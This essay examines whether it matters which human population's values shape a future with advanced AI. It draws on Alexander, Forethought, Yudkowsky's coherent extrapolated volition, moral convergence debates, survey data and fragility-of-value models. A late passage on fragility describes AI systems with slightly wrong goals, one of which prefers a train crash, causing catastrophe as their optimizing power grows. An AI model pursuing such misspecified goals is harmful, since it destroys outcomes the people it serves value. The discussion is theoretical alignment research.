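Many conflicts between people today are over scarce things that advanced technology could make plentiful. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a rich, free and peaceful world of a hundred billion people, which Forethought calls "common-sense utopia". Forethought uses "easygoing liberalism" for the view that such a world would be at least mostly great. An easygoing liberal wants people to be able to live the lives they choose and doesn't much mind what they choose. If A and B would both build a world like this, the easygoing liberal would give both a high score, even if one had more festivals and the other more wilderness.

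Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about individual rulers in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He imagines that AI achieves thousands of years of technical progress in a few years and still does what its controllers want. He thinks Xi Jinping wouldn't put people in camps in that world, because Xi put Uyghurs in camps for fear that they would revolt, and nobody could revolt against someone with that much power. He also thinks Joe Biden wouldn't overregulate small businesses, because none would exist. A ruler could let everybody enjoy the abundance while giving up almost nothing. Alexander requires only that the ruler isn't a sadist, has enough decency not to ruin things, and takes good advice when the AI offers it. He thinks Xi, Biden and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg would all meet these conditions.

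If single rulers can pass this test, whole populations should pass it easily. The weak point is the explanation of the camps, which assumes that rulers repress people only to stay in power. Some people want conformity or national unity for its own sake, and abundance would give them better tools for getting it.

Alexander concludes that switching from one of these controllers to another isn't important enough to "trade off against the chance we survive at all". If extinction scores 0, this is a strong claim, because someone who refuses to accept even an extra 1 percent risk of extinction to get A's future instead of B's must score B's future at least 99 percent as high as A's.

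The main objection is that abundance could expose disagreements as well as end them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But these, like the better hospitals that two populations might both ask for, are largely means to other ends. The essay describes two people who each write a ranked list of the improvements they would make to the world. Both lists start with curing easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, and they may match for a very long way. Eventually the shared items run out, and pursuing the first person's best future rules out the second's. A poor society might never reach that point, but one with superhuman technology could reach it within a generation.

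Some of today's agreement may also come from prudence, since anyone who expresses very unusual moral views risks disapproval and finds it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century. Under intense pressure from the American federal government to stop, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890. Such agreement might disappear once the pressure is gone. But the example can also suggest that it lasts, because most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy, even though their church first gave it up under pressure.

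Alexander still expects some disagreements. People would have to decide who gets the nearest stars, which simulations a person may agree to enter, whether someone may stimulate their own pleasure so thoroughly that they never want to stop, and when people may have children. He thinks the answer to the last question is surely neither "never" nor a wave of trillions of children spreading across the galaxy at nearly the speed of light. He would be content to leave these questions to the National People's Congress, the US Constitution or Meta's corporate charter.

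Someone who holds the total view, which adds up everybody's welfare, could not be so relaxed. Forethought points out that a civilization spread across a galaxy might hold billions of times as much value as one that never left the solar system. On the total view, the rule about children almost entirely determines how much value the future holds, and Alexander leaves that rule to whichever committee is in charge.

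The easygoing liberal can fairly reply that anyone who would refuse to swap common-sense utopia for a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future values that utopia above 0.5, and is entitled to. Forethought admits that its more demanding view isn't intuitively obvious, but suspects that people who refuse are making a mistake similar to thinking that one more promotion will make them happy for good. Forethought thinks that once they lived in common-sense utopia, they would get used to it and notice how much better life could still be. Perhaps they would, but changing one's standards after getting used to something doesn't prove that the new standards are more accurate.

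Two populations could both fall far short of the best possible future and still differ little from each other. Suppose the total view is correct and common-sense utopia scores only 0.1. If A and B would both build something like it, because hardly anybody in either population wants trillions of descendants, their futures might score 0.10 and 0.09. Humanity would lose about nine-tenths of the possible value either way, and only a hundredth would depend on which population had led. The difference in values would matter much here only if one population wanted something far larger than the other did, or something quite different.

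### Caring about what other people want

Two people don't need similar tastes to be safe with each other if each wants the other to be happy. Two readers of Carlsmith's essay came close to this point in a long argument about population growth. The first, whose objection came up earlier, doubted that someone alive today would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though each person would have ten times as much relative power. Larger populations bring more innovation, specialization and trade, which make most people richer. This reader would even prefer an America with 1950s values and four times the real income to the America of the 2020s. The same reader added that the newcomers must not be warlike or form a natural coalition against everybody else.

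The second reader agreed that ordinary newcomers do little harm but had a different explanation. Most people care about one another, and about what others want, for its own sake, but a few don't. Those few cooperate while it benefits them and betray people when it no longer does, and the second reader thought they were damaging enough at about 1 percent of the population. If the population grew tenfold and every newcomer was like this, they would make up 90 percent of it, and the result would be terrible.

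The first reader replied that the world mostly runs on self-interest; as Adam Smith observed, bakers don't provide our dinner out of kindness. In a world of complete egoists, charity might fall from 3 percent of the economy to nothing, but people would still trade, outlaw theft and avoid fraud, because they would have to deal with one another again. The second reader thought this overlooked how much an economy depends on people behaving decently when nobody is watching. Even fraud works only if most people are trustworthy, because otherwise nobody would trust the swindler.

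The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a world in which one population has nearly all the power. Bakers sell bread because they need customers. A population whose machines do all its work would need nothing from anybody else, so self-interest would give it no reason to share. Grace notes that particularly evil people usually behave acceptably because it is in their interests, and she expects such incentives to work on a smaller range of values as agents become more capable. Genuine concern for other people doesn't depend on needing them. If people in B want people in A to get what they want, A's wishes are part of B's goal, even if B finds those wishes baffling.

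A small amount of this concern could make a large difference. Suppose B controls all the resources, and its own projects are worth nothing to A. B gives a weight of *c* to A's satisfaction and 1 − *c* to its own, and the satisfaction of each grows with the square root of the resources it gets. If A's share is *s*, B chooses *s* to maximize

(1 − c)√(1 − s) + c√s

which gives *s*/(1 − *s*) = (*c*/(1 − *c*))². A's score is √*s*, where 1 means that A gets everything.

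| Weight B gives to A's satisfaction | A's share of the resources | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.71 |

With a weight of one-tenth, B gives up little more than 1 percent of its resources, and A's score rises from 0 to 0.11, which is much better than nothing but still far from what A wanted. The result also depends on the assumption that satisfaction grows with the square root of resources. If it grew in direct proportion to resources, B would give A nothing at any weight below one-half.

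The model assumes that B cares about what A wants. But people who care about others often want what they think is good for those others, which can be very different from what the others want. Missionaries, for instance, have sometimes overridden people's wishes because they cared about their souls. Two populations with different ideas of a good life might therefore interfere with each other more if they cared about each other than if they were indifferent. People might also stop caring about others once they have great power. One reader quoted Lord Acton's remark that despotic power always corrupts morality, and argued that people treat one another decently partly because they know their own luck could change.

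*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that, apart from their moral views, people mostly have wishes about their own lives and few about how the universe as a whole is arranged. Because the universe is big, people can resolve most conflicts between such wishes by living differently. Another of Carlsmith's readers imagined a world where everybody wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. Each person's values are useless to everybody else, yet they would all support building a machine that feeds everyone, and they wouldn't need to control it as long as it fed them too. This works for food and most of what people want for themselves, but not for moral wishes about how others should live, and some of the differences between national populations may be of that kind.

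### A small difference compared with what?

Some people say that differences among humans matter little compared with the difference between humans and machines. According to Carlsmith, those who expect AI to kill everybody see asking whose values it will serve as fighting over a poisoned banana. He agrees that the question can divide people and encourage a race, and that the answer won't matter if everybody dies, but he still considers it worth asking. *What's the argument for why an AI future will create lots of value by total utilitarian lights?* makes a milder version of the argument. Its author expects a human future to contain whatever they would value after reflection, simply because they resemble other humans in many ways. The post also says the case that AI would create much less value than humans is weak.

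Differences in values within a country can also make the gap between countries look less special. Alexander's *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, whose title states his own view, quotes a writer called Ozy on American politics. Ozy thinks conservatives are willing to sacrifice justice, equality and happiness to please unjust authorities and help the undeserving rich, and that they must see Ozy as an "incomprehensible moral mutant". Someone who feels this way would not be much comforted to hear that American values will shape the future, and would want to know which Americans' values were meant.

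*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* attributes its concerns about a future run by the Chinese Communist Party more to the system of government than to Chinese values. It cites Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage but scores far better than the mainland on liberalism and pluralism. The comparison is useful, but it is only one case, and decades of democracy may have changed what people in Taiwan want.

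Human differences can be small compared with the gap between humans and machines and still be large enough to matter. Suppose that, by A's values, A's future scores 0.9, B's scores 0.7 and a future run by an indifferent machine scores 0.01. B's future is far closer to A's than to the machine's, but A should still accept an extinction risk of up to 22 percent to get its own future instead of B's, because 0.78 × 0.9 is about 0.7. Alexander's refusal to gamble with survival makes sense only if the two human futures are nearly equal in value, which a comparison with a machine cannot establish.

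## Whether each population's values would converge after ideal reflection

Even a large difference in values might disappear after ideal reflection. If Americans and Chinese would then hold the same values, either population could shape the future with little loss to the other, provided it reflected before it acted. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether people's values would converge, because several theories define what is good by what people would want under better conditions.

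### What counts as ideal reflection

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The last condition matters if normal people in Ohio and Sichuan would still react differently after meeting all the others, because there would then be two ideal observers and no obvious way to choose between them.

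In Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. In one of Railton's examples, a traveler who feels ill and is dehydrated longs for a glass of milk. Milk would be hard to digest, so a better-informed version of the traveler would want the real one to ask for clear liquids. Each person has their own informed version, and the account doesn't require two people's informed versions to agree.

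Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, looks back on his book from thirty years earlier, which argued that something is worth wanting for its own sake only if everybody whose desires could withstand all reasoned criticism would want it. "Everybody" meant every possible reasoner, human or not. Even if all actual people wanted nothing but pleasure, Smith would have regarded this as an accident, because other beings might have wanted something else. Populations A and B need much less agreement than this. If they would end up with the same idealized values, neither has to fear the other's, even if the agreement is an accident of human biology.

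### An AI that acts on idealized values

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used the idea to propose that a superintelligent AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had matured together for longer. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him much.

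A harder case is Fred's plan to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill. If Fred became less hateful, as he hopes to, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as something Fred really wants.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with such predictions. "Spread" means Fred's wish is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on decisions he hasn't made. "Muddle" means it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. He would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as he heard it explained, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

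Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, the AI doesn't simply count votes. A strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent. Preventing something takes less agreement than making it happen. Yudkowsky imagines distant future selves who have an 80 percent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity hasn't made up its mind about something, the AI should leave the options open, and if the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should stop instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, also makes the AI's actions depend on how far most extrapolated people would want the same things.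 (Yudkowsky changed his mind about the detailed rules within two days of writing them, and came to regard them as optional.)

These rules are less neutral than they look. Suppose that after reflection population A still wants the reachable universe left as a nature preserve and population B still wants to settle it. An AI that needs less agreement to prevent an action than to take one will probably leave most of the universe alone, as A wants.

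In the essay, Yudkowsky also tries to give people no reason to fight over whose values the first such AI will have. He considers an objector, Dennis, who thinks it would be fair if he owned the world. Nobody else has any reason to support that, and people who couldn't put their own names into the rule would do best to ask for a rule that ignores all such claims. The proposal should suit religious believers too. If a particular scripture is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would presumably find this out, and the AI would act on it.

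Two countries racing to build AI could accept the same bargain, in which the AI extrapolates everyone's values. A country that is sure its values are right should expect the other country's citizens to adopt them after reflection, so it should lose nothing by accepting. If it refuses, it must doubt that they would ever adopt its values, or suspect that whoever builds the AI will rig the extrapolation. That suspicion is reasonable, but it is a reason to distrust the builders, so closer agreement about values wouldn't remove it.

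### Mistakes that reflection could remove

Many moral disagreements arise because people disagree about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other moral disagreements come from reasoning errors that people would admit once someone pointed them out. If most disagreements are of these two kinds, better information and clearer thinking should bring people's moral views closer without changing what they ultimately care about.

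Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, lists several more explanations of this kind. Two societies may apply the same principle in different circumstances. For example, both might believe that killing is permissible only in extreme situations, but one tolerates infanticide because it is so poor that it faces such situations often. People may also disagree because they have different religious beliefs about how the universe works, because they have something to gain, or because they refuse to reconsider. None of these disagreements should survive ideal reflection.

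Moral realism, if true, would be another reason for optimism about convergence. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, and usually that careful inquiry can discover which. People who start with very different values could therefore reach the same conclusions. Forethought compares this to the evolution of flight. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working wings, but wings evolved more than once because natural selection favored them. Even if there is no moral truth, shared human psychology might lead to some convergence, because everybody would be reflecting with much the same emotions.

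### The magistrate and the mob

Peng and colleagues tested a disagreement that seems hard to explain away in an experiment on Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent. Fitzpatrick describes the study, whose unpublished results John Doris and Alexandra Plakias discussed in 2008. The students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish somebody immediately, the townspeople will riot and kill many people. The authorities don't know who committed the murder, so they frame an innocent man.

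The American students tended to say that the authorities had done the wrong thing. The Chinese students tended to say that framing the man was right, and that the townspeople were the ones responsible for his punishment. The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused pain, and the two groups gave similar answers. Doris and Plakias concluded that different factual beliefs couldn't easily explain the disagreement. They also saw no sign that either group was irrational, and thought both were impartial because the case was imaginary.

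People might also disagree about facts other than those Fitzpatrick mentions. Emma, an invented American student, expects a riot now to kill 20 people. She also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the townspeople will discover the frame-up and start a worse riot that kills 40. If the framed man also dies, she expects framing him to cause 25 deaths (0.6 × 40 + 1), more than the 20 it would prevent. Lin, an invented Chinese student, makes the same calculation but thinks the chance of discovery is only 10 percent, and so expects 5 deaths. With full information, they would agree on the probability. If it were 10 percent, and Emma had objected only because of the consequences, she would then agree with Lin.

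But Emma may still object. She might think that officials must not punish a man they know to be innocent unless it saves at least 1,000 lives, while Lin would accept it to save 10. Learning more about the town will not settle which number is right. Fitzpatrick points out that the two groups still agree on a lot, since the Chinese students' anger at the townspeople suggests that they also minded what happened to the innocent man. Both groups seem to value individual liberty and a peaceful community, but to disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

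Reflection might still narrow the remaining disagreement. Lin could imagine being the man in the cell, and Emma could imagine being one of the people the rioters kill. Emma might notice that she accepts public projects that will predictably kill a few construction workers, and Lin might notice that 10 lives feels too few if the victim is a relative. After that, they could settle on the same number or still disagree widely.

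The difference might not matter much in a distant future where the authorities can always find the murderer. It would matter more if a civilization used the same weights to decide whether it could mistreat a few people, or a few minds of another kind, for the benefit of everyone else.

*Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that answers to this case reveal defects such as partiality, which ideal agents wouldn't have. This is plausible even though the town is imaginary, because a reader who fears corrupt officials may identify with a different character than a reader who fears disorder. Fitzpatrick's main reply to Doris and Plakias is that most moral judgments are fast, automatic and often emotional. For instance, people condemn consensual incest between adult siblings even when they can't give a principle that explains why. The students' answers may therefore reflect norms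 they absorbed as children, and be weak evidence of what they would conclude after years of careful thought.

Doris and Plakias also relied on a disagreement within the United States. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found in surveys that white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call it "extremely justified" for a man to respond to an insult with violence. In a field study, employers received job applications from a fictitious man with a criminal record. Southern employers were more sympathetic if he had accidentally killed somebody in a brawl over his fiancée than if he had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Northern employers treated the two cases alike. If disagreements like these survive reflection, Americans will still disagree with one another as well as with the Chinese.

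The philosopher Brian Leiter thinks that philosophers provide better evidence against convergence than students do, because they come closest to ideal conditions and have disagreed for centuries. Philosophers do know the arguments, but their disagreement is imperfect evidence because they concentrate on the hardest questions and have a professional incentive to disagree. Disagreement among people who have studied ethics for forty years should still lower confidence that values would converge easily, but it can't show whether they would converge after a million years of better thinking.

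### Why survey trends are weak evidence

Surveys over several decades might offer a larger test, since the world has become richer, better educated and more connected. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined 40 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. For each question, they measured how much countries' average answers differed and whether those differences grew over time.

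Twenty-seven of the 40 values diverged, and the overall trend was clear but modest. Across all the questions, the spread grew by 0.004 per time point on the study's normalized scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.005). The median correlation between time and spread was 0.28, so time accounted for about 8 percent (0.28²) of the variation in spread for a typical question.

Countries' values can grow further apart even when all are moving in the same direction. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, reports that support for "emancipative values", which emphasize freedom of choice and equality, rose in almost all the nations sampled. It rose fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Suppose support rises from 50 to 80 percent in population A and from 30 to 45 percent in population B. The gap then grows from 20 points to 35. If B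 is following the same path more slowly, the gap may later close.

The review also describes Christian Welzel's study of 49 nations, in which growing wealth predicted a rise in emancipative values, and those values also predicted growing wealth. Changes like these may have little to do with better arguments. People who no longer worry about food can care more about self-expression, and may have reflected on morality no more than their grandparents did.

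Past convergence is also weak evidence that values would converge after ideal reflection. Forethought offers several explanations for the spread of liberal values that don't involve moral insight. The spread may have been a historical accident, and modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialized first. Liberal societies might do better economically while educated workers are needed, but they would lose that advantage once machines did the work. Or trade and the fear of war might encourage countries to conform. And people today are poorly placed to judge whether values have improved, because they learned their standards from the modern world.

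Apparent progress looks mixed from some points of view. Forethought notes that factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and that the world now slaughters more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year. Somebody who holds the total view might also regret smaller families. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have more than a billion people. And some past reforms happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike. Farmed animals can't do that, and people might design digital minds so that they never do.

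A trend in survey answers can't establish what fully informed people would want, whether it shows values converging or diverging. But Jackson and Medvedev's result weakens one argument for optimism, that the modern world is already making everyone's values more alike.

### Can reasoning bring basic desires together?

Smith originally expected ideal reasoners to converge through the ordinary methods of moral philosophy. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they fit each other. As people's beliefs about what is worth wanting became better supported, their desires would change to match.

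Smith now says that this defense of morality failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who stand in for Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers everything the other says and finds grounds for rejecting it. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up believing that people should follow principles that others couldn't reasonably reject. If there is a right answer, at least one of them must have started from bad premises. But Smith couldn't identify the bad premises without assuming which conclusions were correct, which is what the method was supposed to establish.

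In 1999, David Sobel denied Smith's claim that the desires of rational agents would converge, arguing that Smith gave no good reason to expect this. Full information can correct a mistaken belief about what milk will do to a dehydrated traveler, but it is much less clear how it could correct someone who understands everything about two possible worlds and disagrees with others about which to prefer.

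Sharon Street argues that people could be perfectly coherent and still want appalling or bizarre things, even if no such people have ever existed. An ideally coherent Caligula might want to cause as much suffering as possible, and someone else might care about agony on every day except future Tuesdays. Street thinks neither would be making a mistake by the standards of their own values.

Dogramaci (2021) criticizes a different argument of Street's, from moral disagreement to relativism, arguing that on leading theories of how words get their meaning, such disagreement doesn't support relativism. This may be a good defense of moral realism, but it wouldn't help two populations with incompatible plans for a galaxy, because their plans would conflict whatever their words meant.

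Street's examples are a serious objection to Smith's original claim about every possible reasoner. They are weaker evidence about Americans and Chinese, because neither population is made up of people like Street's coherent Caligula. People who all dislike pain, love their children and get bored might converge with each other even if they would never converge with every possible mind.

Smith has since proposed a more limited convergence that doesn't depend on comparing moral intuitions. On this account, an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, both in its actual circumstances and in a wide range of others. Its own later desires or other agents might undo its plans. Both dangers shrink if every agent wants everybody to have the ability to learn and to get what they want, and also wants not to interfere with anybody's use of that ability. Smith concludes that all ideal agents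 would want to help and not to interfere, whatever else they wanted.

If this is right, A and B might disagree forever about family, art and religion, but neither would override the other, and each would want the other to be able to pursue its own projects. The argument is weakest when one side has far more power, because a population with overwhelming military and economic strength can reliably get its way without caring about anybody else. Smith would answer that its success is fragile, because others would thwart it in circumstances where it had lost its advantage. But this is a reason to care about others only if an ideal agent must be reliable across all those imagined circumstances. A ruthless population could reject that definition of an ideal agent, and Smith leaves the argument that it is the best one for another occasion.

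### Questions that full information leaves open

Forethought argues that even people who agree about most of ethics would still have to settle many details, which it calls "free parameters". They would have to decide exactly what makes a life go well, and whether anything matters apart from how lives go, such as beauty or untouched nature. They would also have to decide how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, and how quickly, if at all, additional amounts of a good fall in value. Two people who both become classical utilitarians would still need to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast number of possible experiences are best. Nobody has yet had most of these experiences, and anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think, can't expect objective facts to settle which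 are best.

Suppose there are ten such questions, and two reflective people have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They will agree on all ten only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The independence assumption probably makes this figure too low, because people who agree on one question are more likely to agree on the next. The calculation also doesn't measure how much either person would lose when they disagree, and disagreement about one detail needn't ruin the future for either of them.

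The outcome of reflection can also depend on the method used. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong describes growing up Chinese American in the Midwest, where family seemed much more important in his home than in those of his European American friends. His friends had duties to their families too, but these weighed on them less. Suppose two people with these backgrounds reflect on how much an adult child owes to aging parents. One method is to imagine the situation from the point of view of everybody affected, giving each the same weight, which will tend to weaken special duties to one's own parents. Another is to keep one's firmest convictions and give up any theory that conflicts with them, which will tend to preserve those duties.

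Full information doesn't determine which method of reflection is better. Each person could choose the method they already prefer, but then a difference in today's values can affect the method as well as the starting point. They could instead use the method they would choose after reflection, but that earlier reflection also requires a method. People's approval of a method after using it is weak evidence that the method is good, since someone brainwashed by a cult may also be grateful for the experience.

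The order in which people encounter arguments may also affect the values they reach. Someone who reads a persuasive book defending selfishness at 20 might never take an interest in the arguments for charity, while someone who met those arguments first might find the same book repulsive. Even if both eventually read everything, what each read first could still have shaped how they understood the rest. One person might therefore have many possible idealized selves who disagree with each other, and a population would have many more.

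All this is a stronger reason to doubt exact agreement than rough agreement. People who reflect in different ways might all reject cruelty but still disagree about whether a long, calm life is better than a short, exciting one.

### Learning the truth and ignoring it

If moral truths exist, people might come to agree on them without changing what they do. Forethought distinguishes two views of how moral beliefs motivate people. On the first, sincerely believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. People who like their lives as they are might then avoid learning inconvenient moral truths, as some already avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity. On the second, a person can accept that something is wrong and not care. For example, many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

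The correct morality might also demand sacrifices that almost nobody would want to make, or recommend a future that most people would find alien. Forethought therefore thinks that moral realism makes people more likely to agree about what is right, but widens the gap between what morality requires and what people want. If there is no independent moral truth, and what is right for each person depends on that person's own idealized attitudes, that gap is smaller, but there is less reason to expect different people to agree.

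If A and B both learn the moral truth but ignore it, the original difference between their values will matter as much as if they had never reflected.

Advanced AI could make reflection much easier. Forethought expects that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, some lasting the equivalent of millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods. AI systems would probably find moral arguments that no human has thought of. The simulations could also provide evidence about convergence. If a billion simulated reflections by one person reached a billion different conclusions, it would be hard to maintain that two populations must reach the same one. Agreement would be encouraging, but it might come from a bias in the AI that ran the simulations.

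People would still have to want the results of reflection. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether those goals are wrong. Somebody committed to a religion or to protecting nature might similarly tell an AI adviser to take that commitment for granted. Forethought also gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment. Most people would presumably buy the present anyway.

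A patient AI could try to explain the reasons, but the arguments might be too far from what the listener already understands. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. According to the essay, most people today would probably reject open-ended reflection as senseless, assume that it wouldn't change their minds, or see their idealized self as an undesirable alien. The essay cites no survey evidence, and people might become more willing to defer to better-informed versions of themselves if early advice turned out well. But the possibility that reflection would bring A and B together is little reassurance if neither intends to act on its conclusions.

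### Reflection as a partly random walk

People's values may look similar today because nobody has reflected for very long. Forethought points out that two walkers who leave the same spot must still be close together after 10 meters, whatever directions they take, but they needn't be close after 100 miles. If their paths differ by just one degree, they will be about 1.7 miles apart by then. Forethought suggests that moral reflection could be at least partly a random walk, in which people drift apart as they meet different arguments, have different experiences and perhaps redesign their own minds.

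A simple version of this model has a surprising consequence for national differences. Suppose each step of reflection moves a person's values one meter in a random direction, independently of everybody else's. If two people start *d* meters apart and each take *n* steps, the average of their squared distance at the end is

d² + 2n

Suppose two typical Americans, or two typical Chinese people, start 10 meters apart, while a typical American and a typical Chinese person start 20 meters apart. After everyone takes 10,000 random steps, the typical distance is about 142 meters between two people from the same country and 143 meters between two people from different countries. Reflection has moved everyone farther apart, and nationality now makes almost no difference to the distance between two people. The two countries' average positions are still about 17 meters apart, as they were at the start,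 because random movements cancel out across millions of people, but that gap is now small compared with the disagreements inside each country.

If people are also pulled toward a common point, perhaps by moral truth or shared human emotions, the two populations' averages converge. If each step removes 1 percent of a person's remaining distance from that point, less than 1 percent of the original gap between the averages is left after 500 steps. The random movements continue, so two people typically end up 10 meters apart, whichever countries they come from.

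The gap between two countries' values would grow only if people in the same country changed their values in similar ways. This is quite possible, because people rarely reflect alone. Americans and Chinese might read different books, argue mainly with their compatriots and consult AI advisers trained by companies in their own countries. The values of people within each country could then shift together, and the two populations could end up much further apart than they began.

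### Who would converge with whom

Forethought considers three scenarios for what would happen under good conditions:

1. Hardly any beings with different preferences converge.
2. Humans generally converge with each other, but not with aliens or AIs.
3. Humans, aliens and AIs converge broadly, or at least a reasonably large fraction of each do.

Forethought considers the second less plausible than the other two, though many people believe it. If only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as possible, people need to agree very precisely to aim at the same one. Shared human preferences seem too vague to produce such precise agreement. Something outside human nature could produce it, such as moral arguments that persuade any intelligent being, or experiences whose goodness is obvious to whoever has them. But these would presumably lead aliens and AIs to the same values too.

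This argument is persuasive about the fine details of people's values but much less so about the broad outlines. Almost all humans find sugar sweet because they share taste receptors, not because sweetness is a truth that any alien would recognize. Similarly, humans might all conclude after vivid reflection that agony is terrible and friendship is good, while a machine without human emotions was not inclined toward either conclusion. Those humans might still disagree about which of a trillion possible pleasures is best. The second scenario would then be roughly true for the main components of a good future but false for the exact details.

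Forethought's argument therefore depends heavily on how much the exact details of an ideal matter. If A would score B's reflective ideal at 0.95 despite their remaining disagreements, the two have converged well enough for most purposes, but if the score were 0.05, their agreement about friendship and agony would matter little.

Forethought mentions that the second scenario has narrower versions, in which people converge only with their compatriots or with followers of the same religion. The version about compatriots is the one that would make it most important which population shaped the future:

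| After ideal reflection | Two Americans | An American and a Chinese person | How much it matters which population leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone converges | Far apart | Far apart | Little |
| Compatriots converge, but the two countries don't | Close | Far apart | A lot |
| All humans converge | Close | Close | Little |
| Humans and AIs converge | Close | Close | Little |

In the first row, an American may be horrified by a future based on Chinese people's idealized values, but would be about equally horrified by one based on other Americans' values. (Each citizen might still want their own country to win because it would give them a larger personal share of the power, but that isn't a reason to prefer their compatriots' values.)

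The second row is hard to defend if people reflect individually. Whatever leads an American and a Chinese person to different answers about pleasure, population size or the worth of nature could also divide two Americans, who already disagree about such things. People in both countries share the same human nature, and any moral truth would apply to both. Nations would be more likely to form separate clusters if each nation's citizens reflected as a group, with their own institutions and AI advisers, and stopped before seriously considering the other group's conclusions.

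## How the shape of values turns a gap into a loss

If populations A and B still have different values after reflection, then in a future built by B, A might lose 2 percent of what it could have had, or nearly everything. The size of the gap doesn't determine which. The reviewer of Grace's earlier essay described fragility as how sensitive the outcome's worth is to changes in the values behind it. Fragility therefore depends both on how the values shape the world and on which way they are changed.

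*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the same error in a computer's values does more harm as the computer optimizes more strongly. The computer controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People score the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The computer's scores are the same, except that it gives the crash a 1. If it sets the switches at random, the average human score is 0.5. One way to model stronger optimization is with a formula that shifts probability toward whatever the computer scores highest. At an optimizing power of 10, the average human score falls to 0.26, and at 50 it is below 0.01.

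Weak optimization of slightly wrong values can even help. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, an AI system with a fixed, imperfect goal causes a catastrophe if it is capable enough, but leaves people better off than before if its capabilities are limited by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' law. A country that makes decisions through elections, markets and committees is a fairly weak optimizer, but it might become a strong one if it used AI systems to search billions of designs for a galaxy.

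How we measure the distance between two sets of values also matters, as another of Grace's critics said. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives an extreme case, in which putting a minus sign in front of a machine's values changes about one bit but makes the machine look for the worst outcome it can find. The two sets of values are close when counted in bits, but what they recommend is not similar at all. The same page adds that small changes usually have small effects. The reviewer and this critic eventually agreed on a clearer question: after which changes does the best feasible future by the new values still score well by the old ones?

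### A guarantee that no survey can provide

One measure of distance is the largest disagreement about any feasible future. The loss can be at most twice as large, as in the earlier example with 0.05 and 0.1, and the proof is short. Write f(x) for A's score of a future x and g(x) for B's, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e on any feasible future. Let a be the future A would choose and b the future B would choose. Then

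f(b) ≥ g(b) − e ≥ g(a) − e ≥ f(a) − 2e

The outer steps hold because the two scores never differ by more than e, and the middle step holds because B likes b at least as much as it likes a. So A loses at most 2e by letting B choose. This is true even if a tenth of a point means different things to the two populations.

The full loss of 2e can happen. Suppose A scores two futures at 0.9 and 0.7, while B scores both at about 0.8 but slightly prefers the one A likes less. Their scores differ by at most about 0.1 on either future, but if B chooses, A loses 0.2.

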